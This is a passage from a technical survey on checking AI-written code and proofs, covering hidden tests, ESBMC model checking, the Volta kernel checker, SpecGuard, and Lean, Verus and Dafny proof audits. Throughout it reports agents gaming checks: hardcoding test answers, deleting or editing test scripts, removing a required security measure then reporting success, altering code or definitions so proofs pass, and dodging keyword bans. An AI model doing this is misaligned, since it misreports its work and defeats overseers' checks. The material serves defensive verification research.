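Ordinary programs raise a similar problem when their author can see the tests. A program can store the expected answers and print them without solving anything. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compares three ways to detect this, using 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each coding agent worked in a folder that contained the problem, the test script and most of the test cases, and could read or edit all of them. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

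In nine of the problems, the tests were faulty or accepted only one of several valid answers. Cheating was much more common on these problems. Codex hardcoded answers in four of the nine, and in one of the 145 problems with sound tests.

The first method held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, and flagged any program that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. It flagged 14 programs across all three agents. Seven were cheating, three used shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Used alone to detect cheating, the method would have misclassified those four. Rejecting them was still correct for filtering on quality, because they did not solve the problem.

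Hidden tests also missed some bad programs. Claude Code wrote three shortcut solutions to sound problems that passed every visible and hidden test because the tests did not cover the inputs where the shortcuts failed. Hiding tests helps against memorised answers, but if the test collection is poor, the hidden tests have the same gaps as the visible ones.

The second method flagged any change to the test files. On the sound problems it flagged only Gemini, which deleted the test script five times after its program had passed and edited it once. All six programs were correct, so a filter based on this rule would have rejected only correct programs. The alerts may still interest anyone studying how agents behave.

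In the third method, a language model read the problem and the finished program and judged whether the program cheated. The researchers tested seven judges on 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, which included 12 confirmed cases of cheating. On the sound problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors. GPT-5 missed no cases but wrongly flagged one program, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cases. On the nine faulty problems, every judge missed at least two cases, partly because the judges did not see the test cases and could mistake a program deliberately written to match a wrong test for an honest error.

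These error rates are probably somewhat optimistic. People reviewed only the programs that at least one method had flagged, plus a few others, so cheating that no method flagged would usually count as honest. Contest solutions are also short and have a clear goal. Gabor and colleagues note that judges were much less reliable on larger software projects in another benchmark, ImpossibleBench.

A judge can also read the programs that pass execution tests. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) applied this to GPU kernels. After hidden tests with four kinds of input and a fairer speed comparison, 453 kernels from five models still appeared correct and faster than PyTorch. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read the code of each kernel, and the audit confirmed that six of them (1.3%) were hacks.

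## Model checking and equivalence checking

Unlike testing, model checking covers every input, within limits that the user sets in advance. A program's state is its current position in the code and the value of every variable. A model checker starts from every possible initial state, follows every possible step, and looks for a reachable state that breaks a given property, such as "never write past the end of an array". If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, the sequence of states that leads there.

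The main obstacle is the number of states, a problem researchers call state explosion. A program with n binary variables has up to 2ⁿ states, so each added variable can double the search. Ten 32-bit integers contain 320 bits, which allow about 2 × 10⁹⁶ combinations.

### Searching a fixed number of steps

Bounded model checking considers only the first k steps of each run and writes the whole search as one logical formula. Let I(s) mean that s is an initial state, T(s, s′) that the program can go from s to s′ in one step, and φ(s) that the property holds in s. The formula is

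BMC(k) = I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬φ(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ))

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". In words, the program starts in an initial state, takes k steps, and breaks the property somewhere along the way. Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2023), in *The FormAI Dataset*, give the same formula with the states numbered from 1. A solver looks for states that make it true. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that there is none, no run can break the property within k steps.

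Take a program that uses x as a position in an array with places 0 to 63:

```
x ← 1
repeat:
    read a key
    if the key is "d": x ← 2x
    otherwise:         x ← x + 1
```

One pass through the loop is one step, and the property is x < 64. At bound 5 the largest possible x is 2⁵ = 32, so the formula has no solution and the checker reports no violation. At bound 6 the solver finds the sequence of x values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, which violates the property at step 6. Only two of the 64 possible sequences of "d" and "not d" reach 64 in six steps, so a random test of that length would find the bug one time in 32. The solver always finds it, provided the bound is at least 6.

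ESBMC, an open-source checker for ordinary C and C++ code, checks only a limited number of passes through each loop. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) describe a bug that this limit hid. A program written by Google's Gemma 3 counts the passes of a loop in a 32-bit integer, which overflows after 2³¹ passes. ESBMC returned "success" with a limit of 10 passes because the researchers had switched off the option that reports unfinished loops. Running the program revealed the overflow on three of its eight tests.

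A method called k-induction can remove the bound. The checker shows that the property holds for the first k steps, and that any k good states in a row lead to another good state. Suppose the example program reset x to 1 whenever x had reached 32, before reading the next key. Then any x below 64 would lead to another x below 64, which proves the property for runs of any length. If the checker finds no such proof, it has to keep unrolling the loop until the loop ends or time runs out.

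### Timeouts

A higher loop bound doesn't always reveal more bugs, because the formula grows with the bound. *How secure is AI-generated Code* (2024) compares ESBMC settings on 1,000 generated C programs. With a limit of one second per program, raising the bound from 1 to 10 increased timeouts from 177 to 684 and reduced the number of programs flagged from 323 to 79. Even with a limit of 1,000 seconds, raising the bound from 1 to 3 reduced the number flagged from 428 to 390. The best results came from k-induction with long time limits.

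When a solver times out, it has found no counterexample but has not shown that none exists, so a timeout is neither an acceptance nor a rejection. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026), which uses ESBMC to check changes to programs, counts timeouts and memory failures as "non-results". It reports each success rate twice, once for the decided cases alone and once with every non-result counted as a failure. If a filter rejects every timeout, its verdicts are partly a matter of chance, because timeouts depend on how busy the machine is. When Mahmud and colleagues ran the same configuration twice, the verdicts differed for 537 programs.

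### Abstraction

Abstraction can shrink the formula by replacing part of the program with a simpler summary that allows everything the real part can do, and possibly more. If the summary can't lead to a violation, neither can the program, so acceptance remains sound. But the summary may allow behaviour the program never shows, and a counterexample based on such behaviour causes a false rejection. The eBPF verifier's ranges cause the same problem.

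*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models propose summaries and a bounded model checker tests them. In one example, a function adapted from AI-generated code reads four bytes starting at an address p. Checking the function without its callers requires a summary of what they may pass to it. A language model first proposes that p can be any non-null address, and the checker returns a counterexample in which fewer than four bytes are readable. No caller in the program passes such an address, so the system tightens the summary to "at least four readable bytes" and checks again. The function now passes, but each caller must meet the stricter condition.

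Before the system reports a bug, it replaces the summaries with the real functions, checks whether callers can supply the inputs, and tries to reproduce the failure by running the code. Tightening the summary after a spurious counterexample, known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, avoids some false rejections but requires more solver calls. In the example, whether the original function has a bug still depends on who may call it. If outsiders can, one of them could pass an address with only two readable bytes.

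### ESBMC on model-written code

In 2023, Tihanyi and colleagues used ESBMC to label C programs that GPT-3.5 had written for the FormAI dataset. They used a loop bound of 1, so ESBMC could return "success" for a program whose bug appeared only on the second pass through a loop. The second version of the dataset, which contains programs from nine language models, corrected this by using k-induction without a fixed bound.

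*The Illusion of Safety* covers 7,223 C++ programs written by three open-weight models and 1,695 accepted human solutions to the same programming-contest tasks. In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) tested functions written by four much smaller models, after two rounds of repair with compiler feedback. They checked only functions from files that compiled and had no obviously unfinished parts.

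| Study | Sample checked | Loop bound | Time limit | Violation reported | No violation found | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tihanyi and colleagues | 106,139 programs | 1 | 30 s | 54% | 46%, including no verdict | not separated |
| *How secure is AI-generated Code* | 310,531 programs | none | 500 s | 62% | 8% | 30% |
| *The Illusion of Safety* | 8,918 programs | 10 | 60 s | 23% | 17% | 60% |
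| *Décalage* | 601 functions | 8 | 30 s | 37% | 30% | 32% |

The last column includes programs that ESBMC could not read. In *The Illusion of Safety*, ESBMC initially failed to read 56% of the programs, including 90% of the human-written ones, mostly because of a single line that loads the standard library. Rewriting that line and making two other small edits reduced the share to 26%. Another 34% timed out.

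A counterexample shows a violation in the checker's model of a program, which can differ from the real program. A violation reported with a counterexample can therefore still be a false positive, although Tihanyi and colleagues argued that this was impossible. In *Décalage*, 179 of the 224 reported violations were inside ESBMC's simplified versions of the C++ library. The other 45, or 7% of the functions checked, were in the generated code, and the researchers did not confirm that these were real bugs.

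ESBMC also allows any input, even one the task rules out. One contest solution in *The Illusion of Safety* computes n − 1, which overflows if n is −2,147,483,648, but the task never supplies that number. Even if it did, the program first creates a list of length n, and the real C++ library would stop it there. Arithmetic overflow accounts for 1,261 of the 2,058 programs flagged in that study, so the study's violation rate is a poor measure of how many programs would fail in use.

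A verdict of "success" was not reliable either. ESBMC found no violation in 882 of the programs that had run at least one test. Sanitizers, which make a program report memory errors and overflows as it runs, had caught an error in 99 of these (11%). The loop bound explains some of the misses. ESBMC also wasn't checking for division by zero, which the sanitizers did report.

The two methods gave opposite results on whether humans or models write safer code. Model-written programs had about twice the odds of a sanitizer-detected error of human-written ones, after adjustment for how many tests they passed. But among the programs ESBMC could decide, the model-written ones had lower odds of an error. ESBMC decided 59% of the human programs and only about 35% of the model-written ones, so its comparison may partly reflect which programs it could handle.

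Using a second judge can make the labels more consistent. *VulnScout-C* (2026) describes a filter for 52,714 generated C samples, some of them intentionally vulnerable. The filter kept a sample only if ESBMC and a language model gave consistent verdicts, which left 63.7% of the samples. Discarding the rest is reasonable when building a dataset, but less so when a user is waiting for a particular program.

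### Volta: comparing a kernel with its reference

Equivalence checking determines whether two programs give the same output for every input. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents Volta, the first such checker for GPU kernels. Volta reads PTX, the assembly language of NVIDIA's processors, so it works whether a person, a compiler or a language model wrote the kernel.

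Volta runs each kernel on symbols instead of numbers. Given a softmax over two inputs a and b, a plain kernel produces the expression eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) for its first output. An optimised kernel that subtracts the maximum m first produces

eᵃ⁻ᵐ / (eᵃ⁻ᵐ + eᵇ⁻ᵐ)

Multiplying the top and bottom by eᵐ gives the first expression, so the two outputs are equal. Volta makes this comparison for every output element.

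A kernel runs hundreds of threads in parallel, and their order can change from run to run. A data race occurs when one thread writes to a memory cell while another reads or writes it, with no synchronisation between them. The result may then depend on the order, and tests may never trigger the race. Volta runs the threads in one fixed order and records which threads have used each cell since they last synchronised. Driscoll and colleagues prove that if this record shows no race, every other order gives the same result. They checked the central step of the proof by computer.

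Volta accepts kernels from a class called structured CTAs, where a CTA is a block of threads that work together. The number of threads and the array sizes must be fixed in advance, and every branch and memory address must be independent of the input data. Most matrix multiplications, convolutions and attention kernels fit, because their loops depend only on array sizes. Kernels that sort a list or pick its ten largest values don't fit, because each step depends on a comparison of the data, and Volta reports an error for them.

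Tracking exact values also avoids some false rejections. Suppose each thread stores its own number in its own cell, reads it back as x, and then writes to cell x. No two threads touch the same cell, but the race detector FaialAA reports a race because it does not track the value of x. Volta tracks the value and reports no race. However, FaialAA can analyse kernels outside the class that Volta handles.

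For kernels in the class, Driscoll and colleagues prove that the method is sound. If Volta accepts a pair, the outputs are equal for all real-valued inputs and all thread orders. The method is also complete for expressions built from addition, multiplication and exponentials of polynomials, so if it finds a difference, some input reveals it. The proof uses the fact that such expressions reduce to sums of the form

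p₁(x)·e^h₁(x) + … + pₘ(x)·e^hₘ(x)

where the p and h are polynomials, and the h are all different with no constant term. Such a sum is zero everywhere only if every p is zero. To see why for a single variable, divide by the exponential that grows fastest. As x increases, all the other terms shrink to zero, so the remaining polynomial must also tend to zero. Only the zero polynomial does, and the argument then repeats for the other terms. Volta can therefore compare two outputs by collecting terms and checking the coefficients. The completeness proof does not cover maxima or nested exponentials, although the software handles the common cases.

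Driscoll and colleagues defined equivalence over real numbers because almost every optimisation changes the order of additions, and with it the rounding. As a result, Volta treats softmax with and without subtraction of the maximum as equivalent, even though the version without it overflows on large inputs. It also treats conversions between number formats as having no effect, so a kernel that rounds intermediate results to 16 bits can pass as a replacement for a 32-bit one. Numerical tests with extreme values are still necessary.

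Volta verified four kernels written by language models. One was a convolution that the models optimised over 13 rounds until it ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's version. Volta checked it in 46 seconds. The other three were matrix multiplications written by Anthropic's Claude Code, and each took 42 to 53 seconds to check. All four kernels passed, so these results don't show how often Volta catches language models' mistakes. Volta did detect five known races in widely used open-source projects, and it passed the versions in which developers had fixed them.

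These times are for a single block of threads. Volta checks the first block of each kernel and assumes the others behave the same way, so a kernel would pass even if only its first block were correct. Each of Claude Code's kernels multiplies 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in 32-by-32 tiles, which takes 16,384 blocks. At 50 seconds per block, checking all of them one after another would take more than nine days, though the work could be divided among many processors.

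### Checking the task itself

Both methods check only the property they are given. ESBMC's built-in properties concern memory and arithmetic, so a program can satisfy them without doing what it is supposed to do. *Décalage* gives the example of a function that should validate a web page but contains only comments and a line that returns "true", so it has no memory errors to find. Volta proves that a kernel matches its reference, including any mistakes in the reference.

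For a coding agent, the property is usually a test suite, and the tests may contradict the written task. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes an agent that faced such a test, removed a security measure the task had told it to keep, and then reported that all tests passed. The paper's system looks for these conflicts before an agent starts work.

SpecGuard has three stages, each performed by a language model. The first reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a runnable function in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The second translates the tests into Lean without judging or repairing them. The third writes a connector that feeds each test's input to the function. Lean then checks a proof that the function fails at least one test. For example, if the description specifies a list in ascending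 order but a test expects [3, 2, 1], the function returns [1, 2, 3] and the proof is a short calculation.

Biyani and Dvijotham tested SpecGuard on 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, after altering the tests to contradict the descriptions. They compared it with a language-model judge that took a majority vote over five attempts. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | SpecGuard | Language-model judge |
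|---|---|---|
| Conflict found | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Conflict proved in Lean | 51.1% | none |
| Wrongly reported no conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarms on unaltered tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The judge found slightly more conflicts and raised fewer false alarms, but it cleared every broken task it didn't flag. SpecGuard instead returned "inconclusive" for about a third of them. Holding back both the flagged and the inconclusive tasks would stop about 92% of the broken ones and roughly 24% of the sound ones. With Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard found 72.8% of the conflicts.

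A Lean proof shows only that the two translations conflict. In a manual audit of 60 proved conflicts, 52 had faithful translations, two were weak and six were spurious. Of 99 incorrect verdicts that Biyani and Dvijotham examined, the connector caused 69% and Lean's proof checking caused none. A description can also leave the tested behaviour unspecified, as it did in 51 of the 349 tasks. If the first stage picks one permissible behaviour and the test expects another, SpecGuard can prove a conflict where none exists.

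Of 22 naturally occurring conflicts from GitHub, it reported nine, eight with proofs, missed one, and returned "inconclusive" for the other twelve.

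## Proof checkers and the rules placed around them

ESBMC and Volta must each find their own argument that a program is correct, and ESBMC often runs out of time before it finds one. The generator can instead supply a proof with the program. George Necula proposed this arrangement, called proof-carrying code, in 1997. The user of a program publishes a safety policy, the author supplies a proof that the program obeys it, and a small checker on the user's machine verifies the proof before the program runs.

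This works because checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one. Proving that 8,051 is not prime can take many trial divisions, but anyone can check the answer, 83 × 97, with one multiplication. The user has to trust only the checker and the policy, so the proof can come from a stranger or from a language model that guessed it. Sun's patch for the eBPF verifier works the same way, and the certificates that Cai and colleagues forged show how much this approach depends on a correct checker.

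### Lean and its kernel

In Lean, the language SpecGuard used for its proofs, a statement is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type, called a proof term. Checking a proof therefore means checking that the expression has that type. Proof terms can be enormous, so people and models usually write tactics, which are short commands such as `simp` (simplify) that build the term.

The Lean reference manual explains that bugs in tactics don't threaten soundness, because a small program called the kernel checks every term that a tactic produces. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. The kernel uses an environment, which is a record of every definition, axiom and theorem that the file has declared or imported so far. New proofs can cite anything in the environment, so one bad entry can support any number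 of bad proofs.

### Verus and Dafny

Verus and Dafny check ordinary code. Verus works on programs in Rust, and Dafny has its own language. In Verus, as *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) explains, a programmer writes preconditions that the inputs must meet and postconditions that the outputs must meet, then adds proof annotations where the tool needs help. The verifier turns all of this into logical formulas and passes them to a solver. Dafny works in much the same way:

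```
method Sum(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures 2 * s == n * (n + 1)
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n && 2 * s == i * (i + 1)
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition, the usual formula for 1 + 2 + … + n. The `invariant` line is an annotation, a claim that holds before the loop starts and after every pass. At the start, both sides of its equation are 0. Each pass raises i by one and adds the new i to s, which keeps the two sides equal. When the loop ends, i equals n, so the invariant becomes the postcondition, whatever the value of n.

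The generator has to find the invariant, which is the hard part. Neither tool produces a proof term for a small kernel to check, so the trusted base includes both the solver and the translation into formulas.

### Compiling without a proof

All three systems have escape hatches, features that make a verifier accept a claim without proof. Lean's best-known one is `sorry`, a placeholder that lets people leave a gap in a long proof and return to it later. A file can also declare a new axiom:

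```
theorem first : 1 = 2 := by sorry

axiom shortcut : False
theorem second : 1 = 2 := shortcut.elim
```

Both theorems compile. Lean prints a warning about the first but not the second. The second proof is valid, but it relies on a false axiom, and anything follows from a contradiction.

In Verus and Dafny, a proof that contains `assume(false)` can establish any postcondition. Verus also has `admit`, which accepts the current goal, and `external_body`, which makes the verifier trust a function's postcondition without reading its code. These features have legitimate uses, since they let programmers state facts about hardware and libraries outside the verified code, as Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) note in *TLA-Verus*.

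A third way for a file to compile without proving the intended claim is to change the claim. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a file defines its own `sqrt` function that returns its input unchanged, then proves `sqrt 4 = 4`. The theorem looks like a statement about square roots, but the proof is valid only for the new function.

### Four layers of checking

People who filter machine-written proofs therefore add further checks around the verifier. For Lean, from cheapest to most expensive, these are:

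| Check | What it does | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Text scan | Searches the source for words such as `sorry` and `axiom` | Words that the file assembles while compiling, and placeholders that leave no word in the source |
| Comparison with the frozen statement | Compares the compiled theorem with the one the task set | Gaps inside the proof |
| Axiom list | Traces every axiom that the proof depends on | Entries that reached the environment without a kernel check |
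| Full replay | Sends the declarations through the kernel again | Corrupted files, and statements that were wrong from the start |

A text scan is a pattern ban, so it can miss code it is meant to block. Xin and colleagues describe a submission to another benchmark, FormalQualBench, that joined "ax" and "iom" during compilation, so the keyword `axiom` never appeared in the source. A scan can also reject a legitimate proof whose comments mention `sorry`.

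Comparing compiled statements avoids both problems because the comparison does not depend on how the text looks. It detects the false `sqrt` since Lean has already resolved which function the name refers to.

For the third check, Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Most filters allow three standard axioms from Lean's own library. A `sorry` in the theorem or anything it depends on appears in the list as an axiom called `sorryAx`.

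### The 19 proofs that rested on a placeholder

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) show how much the third check can matter. They ran three theorem-proving models on PutnamBench, a set of 659 university competition problems in Lean. Each model either wrote independent attempts or worked within a tree search, which directs more attempts towards proof plans that look promising. An attempt succeeded if it compiled and a scan found no `sorry`.

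The researchers then added `#print axioms` to every successful proof. For one model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, many of the solutions depended on `sorryAx`:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems apparently solved | Rested on `sorryAx` | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

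The bad proofs distort conclusions as well as totals. Quadrupling the number of independent attempts seemed to solve five more problems, but only one remained after the audit. Tree search still did better than independent attempts at both budgets, though each figure comes from a single run. Vamshi and Yang don't blame the search method for the bad proofs. The other two models produced no bad proofs on any of the four benchmarks.

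The cause was a known bug involving `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a usable theorem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, explain that in Lean versions before 4.20.0, the tactic could insert a placeholder without triggering the usual warning. The source contained no `sorry`, so a scan for that word could not detect the placeholder. Vamshi and Yang call their check kernel-level auditing, although `#print axioms` only lists dependencies and doesn't recheck the proof in the kernel.

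### What replay adds

Lean lets a file run its own code during compilation, and that code can write to the environment directly. Xin and colleagues reproduce a test case that uses a low-level function to install a theorem called `false`, with the statement `False`, while kernel checking is off. The theorem then looks like any other, and listing its axioms does not expose the problem. A replay tool such as lean4checker starts from a clean state, sends the declaration to the kernel, and rejects it.

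According to Lean's reference manual, replay with lean4checker trusts the structure of the compiled files, so an attacker could craft an invalid file that passes the check. The manual also states that a successful check is meaningful only if the people who wrote the imported libraries are not malicious and the formal statement matches its intended meaning.

In May, Rute (2025) asked on the Lean community's forum for a checker with no known exploits. Rute would accept a few false rejections but wanted the developers to treat any false acceptance like a kernel bug.

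### AXLE, SafeVerify and Comparator

AXLE, a cloud service from Axiom Math, skips replay to save time. Its verification tool compares the compiled statements, checks the axioms, and rejects declarations marked `unsafe`. Xin and colleagues used 1,000 real requests to the service to compare the tool with SafeVerify and Comparator, which both replay the declarations.

| | AXLE | SafeVerify | Comparator |
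|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per request | 0.97 s | 10.1 s | 95.7 s |
| Time for all 1,000, four at once | 2.6 hours | 10.3 hours | 42 hours |
| Requests without a verdict | 0 | 1 | 62 |

At the median, AXLE was about 10 times as fast as SafeVerify and 99 times as fast as Comparator. On the whole batch it was only 4 and 16 times as fast, respectively, because a minority of slow proofs took up most of AXLE's time. Some of the difference comes from loading time rather than strictness, because AXLE keeps Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, in memory, while the other two load it for every request. On a separate set of 5,000 proofs, compiling with a fresh copy of Lean took a median of 5.1 seconds, compared with 1.05 seconds for AXLE.

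AXLE and Comparator agreed on all 938 requests that Comparator decided, accepting 58 and rejecting 880. AXLE and SafeVerify agreed on 992 of 999 requests, and SafeVerify wrongly rejected the other seven.

Those seven proofs used private helper definitions. Lean stores a private name together with the name of the file it came from, so the same helper became `_private.Target…` in the task's file and `_private.Submission…` in the candidate's. SafeVerify searched the candidate's file for the `_private.Target…` name, didn't find it, and rejected the proof.

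SafeVerify rejected seven of the 58 proofs that the other two checkers accepted, or 12%. This rate is more informative than seven disagreements in 999 candidates, because only a good proof can be falsely rejected and few of the candidates were good. Rute would presumably tolerate a 12% rate, but someone who needs a particular theorem may not.

The comparison gives weaker evidence about false acceptance. Comparator found nothing wrong with any of the 58 proofs, but by the same calculation as for passed tests, up to about 5% of the proofs AXLE accepts could be bad. The 880 shared rejections don't lower that limit.

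The requests also came from cooperative clients. Xin and colleagues advise adding a stricter checker for adversarial code, but they also list reinforcement learning as one of AXLE's main uses. Reinforcement learning can lead a generator to produce proofs that resemble an attacker's, even if nobody intends an attack.

### Vero's axiom allowlist

A strict list of axioms can also reject proofs of true claims. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 Lean projects, translated from real software repositories, with 2,705 specifications to prove. In one mode, the agent also writes the code. The grader inserts only the regions the agent was allowed to edit into a fresh copy of the project, which undoes any change to the statements. It then runs `#print axioms` on every theorem and accepts only the three standard axioms, unless a curator has approved others for that project.

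This allowlist rejected 368 specification outcomes across the agents' runs. Four projects, all involving large finite domains, account for 232 of them. Most of the rejected proofs used `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a claim about finitely many cases by running compiled code. The kernel doesn't repeat the calculation, so Lean records an extra axiom stating that the compiled result is right. The related tactic `decide` has the kernel evaluate the cases, which is slower.

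In one project, GPT-5.5 had to prove that converting each number from 0 to 57 to its Base58 character and back recovers the original number, and it used `native_decide`. Ye and colleagues agree that the claim is true and the tactic is legitimate Lean, but they reject the proof because the kernel did not check it. In that run, 25 of the project's 53 specifications passed and 28 failed for this reason alone. Vero counts a project as solved only if every specification passes, so this one failed, but it would have counted as solved if the policy had allowed `native_decide`.

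Most of the 368 rejections therefore seem to result from strict policy rather than bad proofs, although the paper doesn't report how many of the claims were true. For a programmer who wants a working Base58 converter, they are probably false rejections. The policy still has a good reason. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that `native_decide` adds Lean's whole compiler to the trusted base, and that known compiler bugs and code overrides have led to proofs of `False`. Some of the rejected proofs may be easy to repair, since AXLE has a tool that tries to replace `native_decide` with something its checker accepts.

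The allowlist covers only axioms, so it doesn't detect misleading definitions. An agent could define "less than or equal to" for decimal numbers so that it is always true. It would then be easy to prove that any decimal number is less than or equal to any other. Vero uses fixed rules and a language-model judge to look for such definitions.

Ye and colleagues encountered a harder case while developing the benchmark. One submission defined its shortest-path function as whatever answer the specification describes, which made the proof of optimality trivial. It used the `implemented_by` attribute to make the compiled program run an ordinary algorithm instead. The program matched the reference on 20,440 generated graphs, but the proof did not cover the code that ran. Vero now rejects any implementation file that contains this attribute.

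### Structural checks for Dafny and Verus

In Dafny and Verus, a program and its proof are in the same file, so a model that should only add annotations can also edit the code. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) shows a model changing the line `b := a + 1` to `b := a`. In the original program, b could start at n + 1, which would break the model's proposed invariant b ≤ n. The edited program verifies, but it is no longer the program the user asked about.

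DafnyPro uses a structural rule to prevent the model from changing the code it annotates. It removes the annotations from the model's version with Dafny's own parser and accepts that version only if what remains is identical to the original code. Using a real parser matters because cruder methods of removing annotations had damaged 70 of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, a standard benchmark. One such method deleted the first line of an invariant but left the next two, so the program no longer compiled.

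The comparison guarantees that the code is unchanged but not that the proof is complete. If the parser treats `assume false` as an annotation, removing it restores the original program and the check passes. Banerjee and colleagues describe no separate rule against `assume`.

*TLA-Verus* combines both kinds of check. Strelbytska and colleagues translate published designs of distributed systems into Verus, and language-model agents then prove properties of the translated designs. The first check parses the task and the candidate and requires everything that defines the problem to be identical in both. Agents may add proofs and definitions but may not delete anything.

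The second check is still a pattern ban. It rejects the escape hatches `assume`, `admit`, `external_body` and `axiom` unless they were already in the task, and it ignores comments. It also has to catch disguised uses, such as importing `admit` under the name `shh` or hiding `assume(false)` inside a macro.

### When the formal statement is wrong

Even a perfect proof checker does not check whether the formal statement expresses what people meant. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used Lean benchmarks for such mismatches. They wrote programs that search for suspicious statements and ran them on 13 released versions containing 10,318 problems in total.

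Many of the warnings concern Lean's arithmetic. Every operation in Lean has a result, so 2/0 is 0, and for natural numbers 2 − 3 is also 0. A statement such as "if a − b = 0, then a = b" is therefore true for integers but false for Lean's natural numbers, for example when a = 2 and b = 3. When the audit program finds a subtraction or division of this kind, it tries to prove that the problem case can't arise, and gives a warning only if the proof attempt fails.

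The audit produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a machine-checked certificate of the fault, such as a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradict each other. Neither number is an error rate, because the 13 versions include copies of the same problems, many warnings are harmless, and half of the certified faults are axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench.

A faulty statement can cause either kind of error. If it is false, no proof exists, so even a capable generator fails. The researchers corrected 20 such statements by hand, and two models that had solved none of the originals then solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. If the statement is too weak, the checker accepts a proof of something easier than the intended problem. Aristotle, an AI system, proved an easier version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and nobody had noticed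 the mistake in the formal statement until the trivial proof appeared.

A statement can also be vacuously true. Strelbytska and colleagues asked an agent to prove that a published protocol for choosing a leader among several computers never produces two leaders at once. The proof succeeded only because a mistake in the design stopped any computer from becoming a candidate when there was more than one computer.

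Running the verifier without a proof is an easy way to find some empty statements. In *TLA-Verus*, 1,235 of the 13,608 properties that a language model had translated and judged provable were trivial or vacuous. This test would not necessarily find the leader-election fault, because the verifier may need a proof that no candidate can exist.

Language models can help compare a formal statement with the original problem, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore recommend using models to choose which statements people should read.

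Checking that a formal statement matches the intended claim can take longer than finding the proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and that formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17. Later that month, mathematicians were still reviewing the result and checking whether the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim.

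## How outputs get past each kind of check

A bad output can pass a check in five ways. The formal statement may not capture the intended claim, a ban may omit an equivalent construct, a proof may cover a simpler language than the real one, the tests may not reach some behaviour, or the generator may be able to alter the checker. Each problem needs its own fix. For example, adding tests doesn't help if the specification is wrong.

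### Equivalent constructs that a ban omits

Pattern bans have this gap because programming languages usually offer several ways to do the same thing, as the bans on `torch.nn` and `axiom` showed.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, combined a ban with a stronger check. They trained language models to write Dafny programs and proofs for given specifications. The model submits a program, reads the verifier's error messages and tries again, for up to 20 turns. An audit extracts the specification from each submission and compares it with the original. It also searches for escape hatches, ignoring comments and any that were already in the task. The audit can overrule the verifier, and the scores make an unproved assumption worse than giving up:

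| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Complete proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Escape hatch found | −2 or less |

One task came from an exercise about contradictory specifications. The model had to write a method that takes two natural numbers x and y, more than 2 apart, and returns a number whose square lies strictly between them. No method can do this for every input. If x is 4 and y is 8, the next square after 4 is 9, which is too large. The model wrote `assume false` as the method's body and added a comment that the specification was unsatisfiable for some inputs. Dafny reported success, but the audit found the `assume false`, and the submission scored −3.

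On the next turn, the model went back to the list of forbidden constructs. The list included `assume false`, so it reasoned that plain `assume` might be allowed. It drafted a version that searched for a suitable number and then assumed the postcondition it was meant to prove. It noted that this would generally count as unsound and kept looking for alternatives. After 559 lines of reasoning, it reached the length limit without submitting anything, so the audit never checked this draft. The audit is supposed to cover unchecked assumptions in general, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this half of it is "only as strong as the construct list".

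Comparing specifications doesn't have this weakness, because the right answer is known in advance and anything else fails. Conservative rules avoid it too, because they reject any construct that isn't explicitly permitted, including those nobody thought of. The usual fix is therefore to replace the list of what is forbidden with a list of what is allowed, as the axiom check for Lean does. This causes some false rejections, as with the Base58 proofs.

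### Proofs about a simpler language

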